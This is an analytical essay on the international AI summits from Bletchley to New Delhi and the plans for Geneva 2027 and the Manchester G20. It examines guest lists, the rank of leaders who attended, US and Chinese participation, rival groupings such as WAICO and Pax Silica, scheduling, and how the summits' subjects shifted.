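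Agreement also gets harder as more governments are invited. Suppose every government has to accept a sentence before it goes into the declaration, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting. With 28 governments, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. With 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get back to 75%, the host would have to soften the sentence until each government had only a 0.3% chance of objecting. Real governments object in blocs, so the chance of agreement falls more slowly than this, and a host can publish the text without the dissenters' names.

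The summits fit this only loosely. Every government that attended Bletchley's sessions accepted its declaration, while in Paris 58 of more than 100 countries signed. Yet 89 countries eventually endorsed the New Delhi text, about three-quarters of the number that took part. A large meeting can collect many signatures if the text requires little of the signatories. A small meeting doesn't guarantee firm wording either, since the Bletchley Declaration was also vague. A smaller group within that summit reached the agreement on testing models, which is one reason some reformers want two tracks of membership.

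The effect of a short guest list on prestige is harder to predict. Ministers and professors are flattered by an invitation that few others receive, but presidents get prestige mainly from being among other presidents. The G7 can be both small and prestigious because its leaders attend every year out of habit. Britain also kept its guest list short, but leaders had no habit of attending its summit, and most skipped it. France and India invited more people, and more leaders came.

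### What company chiefs add

Companies were involved in the AI summits before there was a guest list. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. (A House of Lords committee had proposed a similar summit in 2018, to be held in 2019.) Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and Sony also confirmed that they would send executives (The Irish News, 2023).

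A head of government can gain more from meeting AI executives than from meeting another prime minister. Macron's government announced more than €109 billion of investment around the Paris summit. In New Delhi, Modi posed with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and AI companies signed deals with Indian firms all week. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, thought the New Delhi summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

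This attraction is weakest for the American president, the leader hosts most want, who can invite Altman to the White House at any time. The president of a small country may be able to get an hour with him only at a summit. The AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched in July 2026 with the heads of Salesforce and the UN's telecommunications agency, fits this pattern. Its roughly 44 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies alongside heads of state and government. Tanner and colleagues list leaders from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, none of which builds leading frontier models.

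France later reversed the method. Leaders were already coming to the G7 summit it hosted in Évian in June 2026, so it invited AI companies to join them. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce attended a working lunch with the leaders on regulation, networks and infrastructure. This approach lets a host use executives for the discussion rather than to attract leaders.

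Company chiefs can also distract a summit from its subject. Many of the firms that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks had done so by the time of the Paris summit, but according to CSIS none of them presented a framework there, and they showed new products instead. Mixing executives, leaders and a large public also causes practical problems. In New Delhi, motorcades closed roads across the city and some delegates could not reach their own panels. Organisers then restricted entry to the hall at short notice, apparently for security, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis spoke in a hall that was less than half full.

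### Why the United States can send a deputy

Biden had backed Sunak's plan for a summit but sent Kamala Harris in his place. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required American developers of any system more advanced than those that already existed to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Harris said the White House intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy", according to TechInformed.

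The United States then announced its own AI safety institute on the first day of the British summit. Britain had suggested such a body, but American officials were reportedly wary of giving British experts too much access to American systems. Sunak still got most of what he wanted, including a partnership between the two institutes. But the most important new rule for frontier developers had been made before ministers met at Bletchley, without negotiation with any foreign government.

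The United States could do this because the companies are mostly American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. A president, unlike a summit declaration, can order these companies to report to Washington. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Perrigo that with production so concentrated, there is no "forcing function" to make the world coordinate. He thinks the countries that build the systems don't really need input from the rest.

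The United States loses little if the talks fail, but other governments need its signature to make a text on frontier AI meaningful, and a deputy can give or withhold that signature.

JD Vance showed in Paris that a deputy can state a country's position about as clearly as a president could. In his first speech abroad as vice-president, he told the leaders' session that the United States would work with partners, but on its own terms, and he attacked European rules on data protection and online content by name. Ursula von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left the hall. The United States didn't sign the statement.

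A year later the White House sent someone more junior, Michael Kratsios, who said much the same. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the New Delhi summit. Many governments there feared depending on American technology, and Kratsios offered to sell them American-built data centres and systems that they would own. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which suggests that the White House saw nothing in it that amounted to governance. At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, spoke for the United States.

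Meanwhile, the American government has been arranging domestically some of what the smaller group at Bletchley promised. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order states no purpose for that access beyond identifying which models the order covers, and that nobody knows how it will fit with the centre's testing. Even with these gaps, a president can seek early access to a new model without travelling to a summit.

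Other governments can also get access to companies' models without a president's involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that when the company gave Britain's safety institute access to its model, the institute started large-scale tests at once. Ritchie and colleagues attribute this to the institute's skilled staff and its speed.

### The argument over inviting China

Britain also needed China, and inviting it was a political risk for Sunak at home. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had visited Beijing in August 2023 and called it a mistake to isolate China. Weeks later, news of a parliamentary researcher's arrest under the Official Secrets Act set off a row about Chinese spying. The government still invited China, and Cleverly said this was because China is one of the leading nations in AI, as LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy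 row* (2023) reported.

*Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), published in the state-run China Daily the day before LBC's report, also blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the improvement in relations. Sunak therefore faced critics who opposed inviting China at all, while China would resent being invited to only part of the summit.

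Domestic criticism grew louder as the summit approached. A week before it, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and that he should withdraw it. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, she argued, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that others had likened the policy to appeasement. Truss also pointed out that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, according to Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

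Sunak's team replied that an agreement without China would mean far less. Elon Musk said the summit would be "pointless" without the Chinese. Truss's objection is weaker than it seems, because the declaration contained nothing that China or anyone else could break. It would have been a serious objection to a binding agreement without inspections.

Sunak took the political damage of inviting China without knowing whether its officials would attend. A week before the summit, Beijing had accepted, but he still could not say with "100% certainty" that they would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. China did send a delegation, led by a vice-minister, and signed the summit's declaration. Its officials were invited to the first day but excluded from the second, an arrangement each side could defend at home.

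China's participation in the later summits has been uneven. It signed neither government text in Seoul, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, joined the American companies in making the voluntary safety commitments there. Six days before the Paris summit opened, Rojas (2025), in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, named Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang as the expected Chinese attendee, but China sent a different vice-premier.

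Perrigo offers two explanations for China's near-absence from New Delhi, that the date clashed with Chinese New Year and that India is China's strategic adversary. The holiday alone could explain a thin delegation, but across the four summits, the rank of China's representatives seems to follow its relations with the host fairly well. It was highest in France, modest in Britain, where there was a dispute about spies at the time, and lowest in India.

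### Shanghai and Washington as rival hosts

China also has a summit of its own. Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference began as a technology fair, and the government now combines it with a high-level meeting on governance. In 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, and Xi himself opened the conference the next day.

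WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None of the founders named in press reports belongs to the G7. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. Eight more countries had joined by early August, when WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

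China did not need many foreign leaders for this. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories, with a Kremlin official for Russia. According to Fudan University (2026), Iran, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania sent only their ambassadors to sign two weeks later, and Vietnam sent a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy without an ambassador. The only foreign president Xinhua mentions at the conference is Kazakhstan's Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. An ambassador can bring a country into an international organisation if the government at home has already decided to join, so a formal commitment does not require a senior signatory. But the commitment here is to join a body, and the ministry's account gives that body's aims and address without mentioning any limits on how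 members build AI.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, three weeks before the Shanghai signing. Argentina, Chile, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and four others joined Pax Silica there. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

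| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Size in summer 2026 | 29 founders, then 8 more | 24 signatories, including the EU |
| Basis | Agreement creating an intergovernmental organisation | Nonbinding declaration |
| Main purpose | International cooperation and governance of AI | Secure supply chains |
| First practical steps | Choosing leaders and rules | Up to $50 million for each of three projects, starting with cargo tracking in Panama's ports |

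The United States has most of the AI companies, but it needs other countries' minerals, factories and ports, and it has called its own meetings about these. This fits the idea of the outside option well, because the American government puts effort into a gathering when it wants something from the countries it invites. China, which has less computing power and faces American restrictions on chips, wants recognition and partners, and WAICO offers both.

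A country can join both clubs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its prime minister had been to New Delhi in February. Rivalry between the large powers gives a government like Kazakhstan's a reason to attend everything. It also means that the host of a general AI summit now competes with two richer hosts for the same ministers.

### Does rivalry explain the low rank?

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, which is evidence against a common explanation for their absence from AI summits: that the United States and China are rivals, and neither leader wants to share a stage or make concessions in front of the other. They discussed AI at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi spent three days in Washington in September, and they met again in November at the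 APEC summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug. They expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

These meetings have covered AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for handling serious incidents. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in the same week, so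 the two leaders can evidently compete and talk at the same time.

The record of the AI summits is also hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry with China keeps leaders away. China took no part in the leaders' video session in Seoul, so Biden could have joined from his desk without meeting a Chinese official, but he left it to Harris. China was nearly absent from New Delhi, where the United States sent its most junior delegation. The two countries sent their highest-ranking pair of representatives, a vice-president and a vice-premier, to Paris during a trade war. Both governments endorsed the summit's text at Bletchley, under Biden, and at New Delhi, under Trump. Rivalry with China also cannot explain why the leaders of Britain, Germany, Canada and Japan missed New Delhi.

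Rivalry did keep Chinese officials out of the closed sessions at Bletchley and make the invitation politically difficult for Sunak. It also helps to explain why Beijing and Washington each formed its own group, and it limits what Xi and Trump will accept. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

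The evidence does not rule out a subtler version of the argument, in which rivalry keeps the American and Chinese leaders away from third countries' summits because it leads them to meet one-on-one. Each may regard the other as the only counterpart worth bargaining with over AI, and so see little use in a meeting where a hundred other governments also want to speak. Leicht's point about leverage leads to the same conclusion.

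Even a host who got both presidents to attend could not count on a firm promise. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that three days of talks in Washington had produced no major breakthroughs. When the White House announced the incident channel, it did not make clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

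## Choosing the date and the format

Once the guest list is settled, the host has to find two days when the guests are free, and leaders have few such gaps in their diaries. The UN General Assembly takes up part of September, and the G20 and the UN climate conference usually follow before the end of the year. In 2025 and 2026 the G7 met in mid-June. Elections, budgets and public holidays fall on different dates in different countries. With travel, a two-day summit in Seoul might take a European leader four days.

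Early notice helps because leaders' staff fill their diaries months ahead, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong. An election can remove a leader who has accepted, and a war can change every leader's priorities. If ten leaders have accepted and each independently has a 5% chance of cancelling because of a crisis at home, the host has about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One cancellation can also lead to others.

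### Autumn 2023

Rishi Sunak announced the first AI summit on 7 June 2023, but the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave the date only as "this autumn". When the government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives on 10 August, it still hadn't finalised the date or guest list. Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's bulletin from that day, reported that many people doubted Britain would keep to its timetable. The government announced the dates and venue later that month, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park to host AI safety talks in November*. The summit opened 21 weeks after Sunak's announcement, but guests had a firm date for fewer than 12 of those weeks.

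The dates were Wednesday 1 and Thursday 2 November. They did not clash with the UN General Assembly, but Joe Biden was due to host the APEC leaders in San Francisco two weeks later, and the UN climate conference opened in Dubai at the end of the month.

On 15 September, Akin wrote that Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau, Ursula von der Leyen and Kamala Harris had reportedly confirmed that they would attend. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and war followed in Gaza. Two weeks after the attack, Bloomberg reported that Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader apart from the host who had accepted.

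| Guest | Mid-September | 21 October | In the end | Reason reported for absence or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, United States | — | Not coming | Sent Harris | None |
| Kamala Harris, US vice-president | Reportedly confirmed | Expected | Came | — |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | Reportedly confirmed | Undecided | Stayed away | None |
| Justin Trudeau, Canada | Reportedly confirmed | Not coming | Stayed away | None |
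| Olaf Scholz, Germany | — | Not coming | Stayed away | None |
| Fumio Kishida, Japan | — | Undecided | Stayed away | None |
| Giorgia Meloni, Italy | — | Coming | Came | — |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | — | Unlikely, though he had planned to come | Stayed away | The war |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Reportedly confirmed | In doubt | Came | The war |

The September confirmations may never have been firm. The Institute for Government (2023) wrote on 26 October that Harris had confirmed "only today", almost six weeks after Akin's bulletin, and that von der Leyen still had not. Macron and Trudeau may have withdrawn, or British officials may have told reporters whom they expected to attend.

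The government revealed little beforehand about who would attend. Eleven days before the summit, it told Bloomberg that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance". On 30 October, two days before the opening, Sunak's spokesman still could not give reporters an updated list, according to the Press Association's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023). He denied that other leaders were snubbing Sunak and refused to comment on reports that Britain had upgraded China's invitation from a more junior figure to Xi Jinping. The Independent reported that Harris would attend only on the Thursday.

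The only reason anyone gave at the time for staying away was the war, which unnamed people cited to Bloomberg when speaking about Netanyahu and von der Leyen. None of these reports quotes Biden, Scholz, Trudeau or Macron on why he would not come. The British government said it is "entirely normal" for delegations to vary in rank.

Commentators suggested other reasons. Anand Menon, the think-tank director, told Bloomberg that global approaches to AI would emerge from meetings between the United States and the EU, because Britain's market was too small to give it much influence. The Institute for Government mentioned complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks, but did not say these had kept any particular leader away. A senior British minister told Bloomberg that Washington supported Britain's efforts but was prepared to leave it the tricky job of bringing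 countries together. If so, Biden had a reason to support the summit without attending.

The war explains the other absences less well. Several of the absent leaders had urgent work to do on it, but so did Harris, Guterres and von der Leyen, who all came. Sunak and Meloni used the summit to discuss the Middle East. For leaders who, unlike Netanyahu, are not running the war, a crisis can be a reason to meet as well as a reason to stay at home.

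The short notice is also a plausible cause, but probably a minor one for Biden. He had known about the summit since June, when Sunak visited him at the White House, and could have asked for a date that suited him. The date was announced in late August, which may have been too late for Scholz or Trudeau, but nobody reported this.

### Seoul by video

South Korea and Britain asked much less of leaders for the second summit, in May 2024, holding the leaders' session by video on the first day and bringing technology ministers to Seoul on the second. The organisers had always billed the event as a "mini summit" ahead of the full summit in Paris, according to Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024).

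Three weeks before the Seoul summit, Reuters reported that the Canadian and Dutch governments had said they would not attend. The EU's three main technology regulators, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Věra Jourová, were also staying away. The US State Department promised representatives but would not name them, and Switzerland was sending an ambassador. Brazil had not decided because it was hosting a G20 event the same week. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, declined because an injury made it hard for him to fly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was concentrating on the Paris summit, though it had no particular objection to Seoul.

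Only Brazil and Hinton gave reasons for not attending that a different date or venue might have resolved. Others suggested why interest was fading. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought it would be hard to go beyond the broad agreement reached at Bletchley because governments' approaches differed so much. Mozilla's Linda Griffin said that "nothing will ever live up to a first gathering of its kind".

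At least eight leaders took part, including the Korean host, compared with two at Bletchley, although Reuters' sources had expected far fewer leaders and ministers this time. Trudeau took part even though his government had said it would not attend. Canada may have been declining to travel rather than to join the call, or it may have changed its mind. But CSIS found that overall attendance was down and news coverage "a bit lower", as one would expect of a mini summit.

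A video session saves leaders the journey, which helped Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol get more of them to attend. The host still has to find a time when everyone is awake: eight in the evening in Seoul is noon in London and seven in the morning in Washington. The bigger drawback is that leaders lose most of what they travel for, because they cannot talk privately between sessions or get good photographs together.

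The written results did not obviously suffer. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul that their AI safety institutes would cooperate as a network, which CSIS counted as one of the summit's substantive outcomes. But if a dispute had still been unresolved that day, the leaders would have had few ways to settle it privately.

### Why the summits are not twice a year

At Bletchley, Sunak promised a summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology. Only Seoul came close to that schedule. France postponed its summit to 2025, and each interval since has been longer than the one before. According to the dates in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Seoul came six and a half months after Bletchley, and Paris almost nine months after Seoul. New Delhi came twelve months after Paris, and Geneva will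 come sixteen months after New Delhi.

Reuters does not say why France postponed the Paris summit, and nothing in the reporting shows that the French were thinking about the American presidential election. A six-month interval would have put the summit in November 2024, the month of that election, when the US delegation would have represented a government that was either fighting to stay in office or about to leave it. By February 2025 Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks, and JD Vance came to Paris to explain a new policy. Biden's government had signed both the Bletchley and Seoul texts and might well have signed a third, so the delay probably lost France an American signature. That signature would have been of doubtful value, because it would not have bound Trump's government.

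Even without elections, six months is very little time between summits. A new host has to choose a subject, find a venue, raise money and negotiate a text, and the guests need to show some progress since the last meeting. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, drew on a workshop with organisers of previous summits and considered a twice-yearly schedule among other options. They recommended one summit a year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to deal with urgent questions and check progress. They also wanted participating countries to choose each host two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts to work together.

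The series has adopted part of this. In a later briefing, also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) noted that governments had announced hosts as far ahead as 2028. But the series still relied on improvised staffing and on agendas set by each host, and the briefing again called for technical meetings between summits.

A slower schedule gives agreements more time to become outdated. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would multiply by about 1.8 to 2.8 in six months, and by about 5 to 16 in the sixteen months from New Delhi to Geneva. If leaders agree on a threshold for dangerous systems at one summit, many models could pass it before the next. Ministers and experts can update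 a technical threshold without the leaders, which is a good reason for them to meet between summits.

### New Delhi and Lunar New Year

The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, described it as one of the largest AI summits held in the Global South. Lunar New Year fell on the second day, 17 February. China largely shuts down for the holiday, and South Korea, Vietnam, Singapore and several neighbouring countries also take time off.

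The attendance is consistent with the idea that Lunar New Year kept people away. None of the eleven foreign leaders reported by the press to be in New Delhi came from East or Southeast Asia, and China's delegation was thin. The year before, the holiday fell on 29 January, twelve days before the Paris summit, and China sent a vice-premier. India might have had a more senior Chinese guest if it had moved its summit by two weeks.

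The Lunar New Year holiday explains other absences less well. Japan does not celebrate it, yet its prime minister stayed away, as did the leaders of Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy. The holiday also cannot explain why the White House sent its science director. China had a difficult relationship with India as well as a bad date, and no Chinese official has publicly blamed the calendar. The holiday probably lowered the rank of some Asian delegations, but few G7 leaders would have come to India in any week.

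### The calendar for 2026 and 2027

The next host has to compete with the same handful of annual leaders' meetings that Sunak did, and with a growing number of meetings about AI.

| Date | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, with AI executives at a leaders' lunch | Évian |
| 25–26 June 2026 | Pax Silica summit | Washington |
| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
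| 7–10 July 2026 | AI for Good Global Summit | Geneva |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World Artificial Intelligence Conference | Shanghai |
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit | Miami |
| May 2027 | Second UN Global Dialogue | New York |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit | Geneva |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit | Manchester |

The UN Global Dialogue is the closest competitor. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), but few governments treated it as an occasion for leaders. The United States sent an official rather than a minister, and a director-general of the European Commission, also an official, delivered the EU's statement. The UN held the dialogue in the same week and city as two other meetings, AI for Good and a forum on the information society, so delegates could attend all three on one trip. That made the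 dialogue easier to attend, but it didn't persuade the United States to send anyone more senior.

The dialogue may not compete for long. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. It will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the dialogue.

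Switzerland has given its guests far more notice than Britain did. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates of the Geneva AI summit at the UN dialogue on 6 July 2026, fifty weeks ahead. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government expects to spend almost 6 million Swiss francs. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the work. Her job includes attracting senior figures from Switzerland and abroad. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has said that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

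The Swiss are also courting India, the previous host. In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met Narendra Modi in New Delhi and called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). This is a sensible start, because leaders often return visits. But the Swiss presidency passes to another minister every January, so Modi, or any other leader who accepts in 2026, would meet a different president at the summit.

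Another advantage of Geneva is that almost every government already keeps diplomats there to deal with the UN, so even the poorest will be able to take part easily. But that could become a problem, because leaders will find it just as easy to send their ambassadors instead of going themselves.

When there are more meetings, governments and companies can choose among them, as Mozilla did when it skipped Seoul for Paris. A government can save a promise for the event where it will get the most attention or the most in return. The Geneva summit comes about a month after the UN dialogue in New York and five months before the G20 in Manchester. If the 2027 G7 keeps to mid-June, its leaders will meet within days of the Geneva summit. Some leaders might add Geneva to a trip they are already making, but others will feel they have spent enough time abroad.

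Velasco, Martinet and colleagues warned in 2025 that a growing number of parallel efforts could draw political attention away from the summit series. They proposed concentrating on the most advanced systems, which no other forum took as its main subject. That would give leaders a reason to attend the Geneva summit that the UN dialogue, with its much wider agenda, could not easily offer. Switzerland's two official priorities are broader: using AI for innovation and social progress, and creating the conditions for trustworthy development.

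### Using a meeting that leaders already attend

A host can avoid many of these problems by putting AI on the agenda of an existing summit. The leaders are coming anyway, so attending for AI takes almost no extra time. Sunak's experience suggests how much this matters. According to the British announcement of June 2023, he had recently discussed AI with all the other members of the G7, who had taken up the subject at their annual summit in Hiroshima that May. When he held a separate summit on AI less than six months after Hiroshima, only one of their leaders came.

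France tried this at Évian in June 2026, when it brought AI executives to lunch with the G7 leaders. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, called the session "highly significant". G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session only once before, in 2011, when France hosted the heads of internet companies at Deauville. France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the Évian discussions, so a host can bring other countries into a small group's summit.

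The results on frontier AI were modest. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and their clearest commitments on AI concerned children, including age-appropriate systems and joint action against AI-generated abuse material. The rest of their AI talks focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. In May the G7 had updated the reporting scheme of the Hiroshima AI Process, its voluntary guidelines for AI developers, but the leaders' texts did not mention it.

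The year before, AI had barely been on the agenda. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reported that the leaders in Kananaskis, Canada, dealt with the Middle East, Ukraine, trade and energy, and that the governance of the leading AI systems was mostly absent. Leaders already attend regular summits, but AI has to compete there with every other subject they care about.

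Britain now wants to do this on a larger scale. It takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, when Trump hosts the group in Miami, and will hold the next summit in Manchester. The group consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, and produces 85% of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Unlike the G7, it includes China and India.

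On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI would be at the centre of Britain's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact". The plan starts from the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and it has four parts, which Burnham calls guardrails. People must be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept out of the reach of bad actors. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

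Burnham presented all this as the start of a conversation. He said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and was "moving into our convening role in the G20". He also credited Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute, which now advises Burnham and is due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit.

The G20 has advantages for Burnham. Leaders already expect to attend, so they don't have to justify to voters a trip to talk about AI. A G20 presidency also includes a series of ministerial meetings at which officials can negotiate before the leaders arrive. Burnham has about a year to prepare, whereas Sunak had five months to organise a summit from scratch.

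But the most important guest can stay away even from a regular summit. The United States skipped the leaders' meeting at APEC in 2025, and a few weeks later it boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg. If Trump dislikes the agenda for Manchester, he could skip that summit too, and Britain would have risked a whole G20 summit for one subject.

Meeting time is also limited. If each of the 21 members speaks about AI for five minutes, an hour and three-quarters will pass before anyone has replied. The Cabinet Office announced the Manchester summit in September as a way to reinforce economic stability, and its announcement does not mention AI. Burnham has since moved AI to the top of the agenda, but a financial crisis or a war could move it down again.

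The G20's membership is also a problem, because at least 70 of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no seat of their own and would have little say in any text the G20 agreed. Some of them matter a good deal for AI, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute. Britain can invite guests, as France did at Évian, but each one makes the first round of speeches longer.

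The hardest obstacle is political, and a better date would not remove it. A regular summit can bring Burnham and Trump together without making Trump want an agreement. In September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

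The G20 calendar also fits badly with Burnham's own warning. He told the committee that the decisive choices about AI would have to be made in the coming period, and his office called for "urgent international agreement". The Manchester summit is twelve months after that appeal. At the UN panel's estimated rate of progress, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would grow between three and eight times in that time.

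Burnham could use the Geneva summit to shorten the wait. Ministers and technical experts could settle the details of standards there in June, away from the G20's other business, and leaders could endorse the standards in Manchester in November. Switzerland might not like hosting a preparatory meeting for another country's summit, but this plan would give governments a reason to send people who can negotiate to Geneva, whatever their rank.

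## Choosing the subject and agreeing the text

A host also chooses the summit's subject, which has changed a lot since Britain held the first one as the AI Safety Summit. Leaders who attended could look responsible about a frightening technology, but they had little else to gain. Any serious result would have restricted an industry that most governments want to expand.

### From safety to action to impact

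The second summit dropped "safety" from its title. South Korea called it the "AI Seoul Summit", and the leaders there put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "interrelated goals" and looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. CSIS treats Paris as the break with the first two meetings, but the French had evidently chosen the word "action" by May 2024, more than five months before Americans re-elected Donald Trump. His election therefore can't explain the title, though it may explain some of the tone in Paris.

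CSIS took the "Action" in the AI Action Summit's name to mean getting people to use AI. The organisers ran five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The agenda ranged from culture to energy, which gave leaders plenty to announce. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France and used his speech to promote the country's nuclear power stations to companies that need electricity. Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for AI in Europe. Investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of this, and the European Commission would add the rest.

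Nobody has shown how much of this money the summit brought in. Companies often time announcements to coincide with events, and some of the data centres would probably have gone to France anyway. But investment gives a president a figure to announce on stage, which a testing standard for dangerous models does not.

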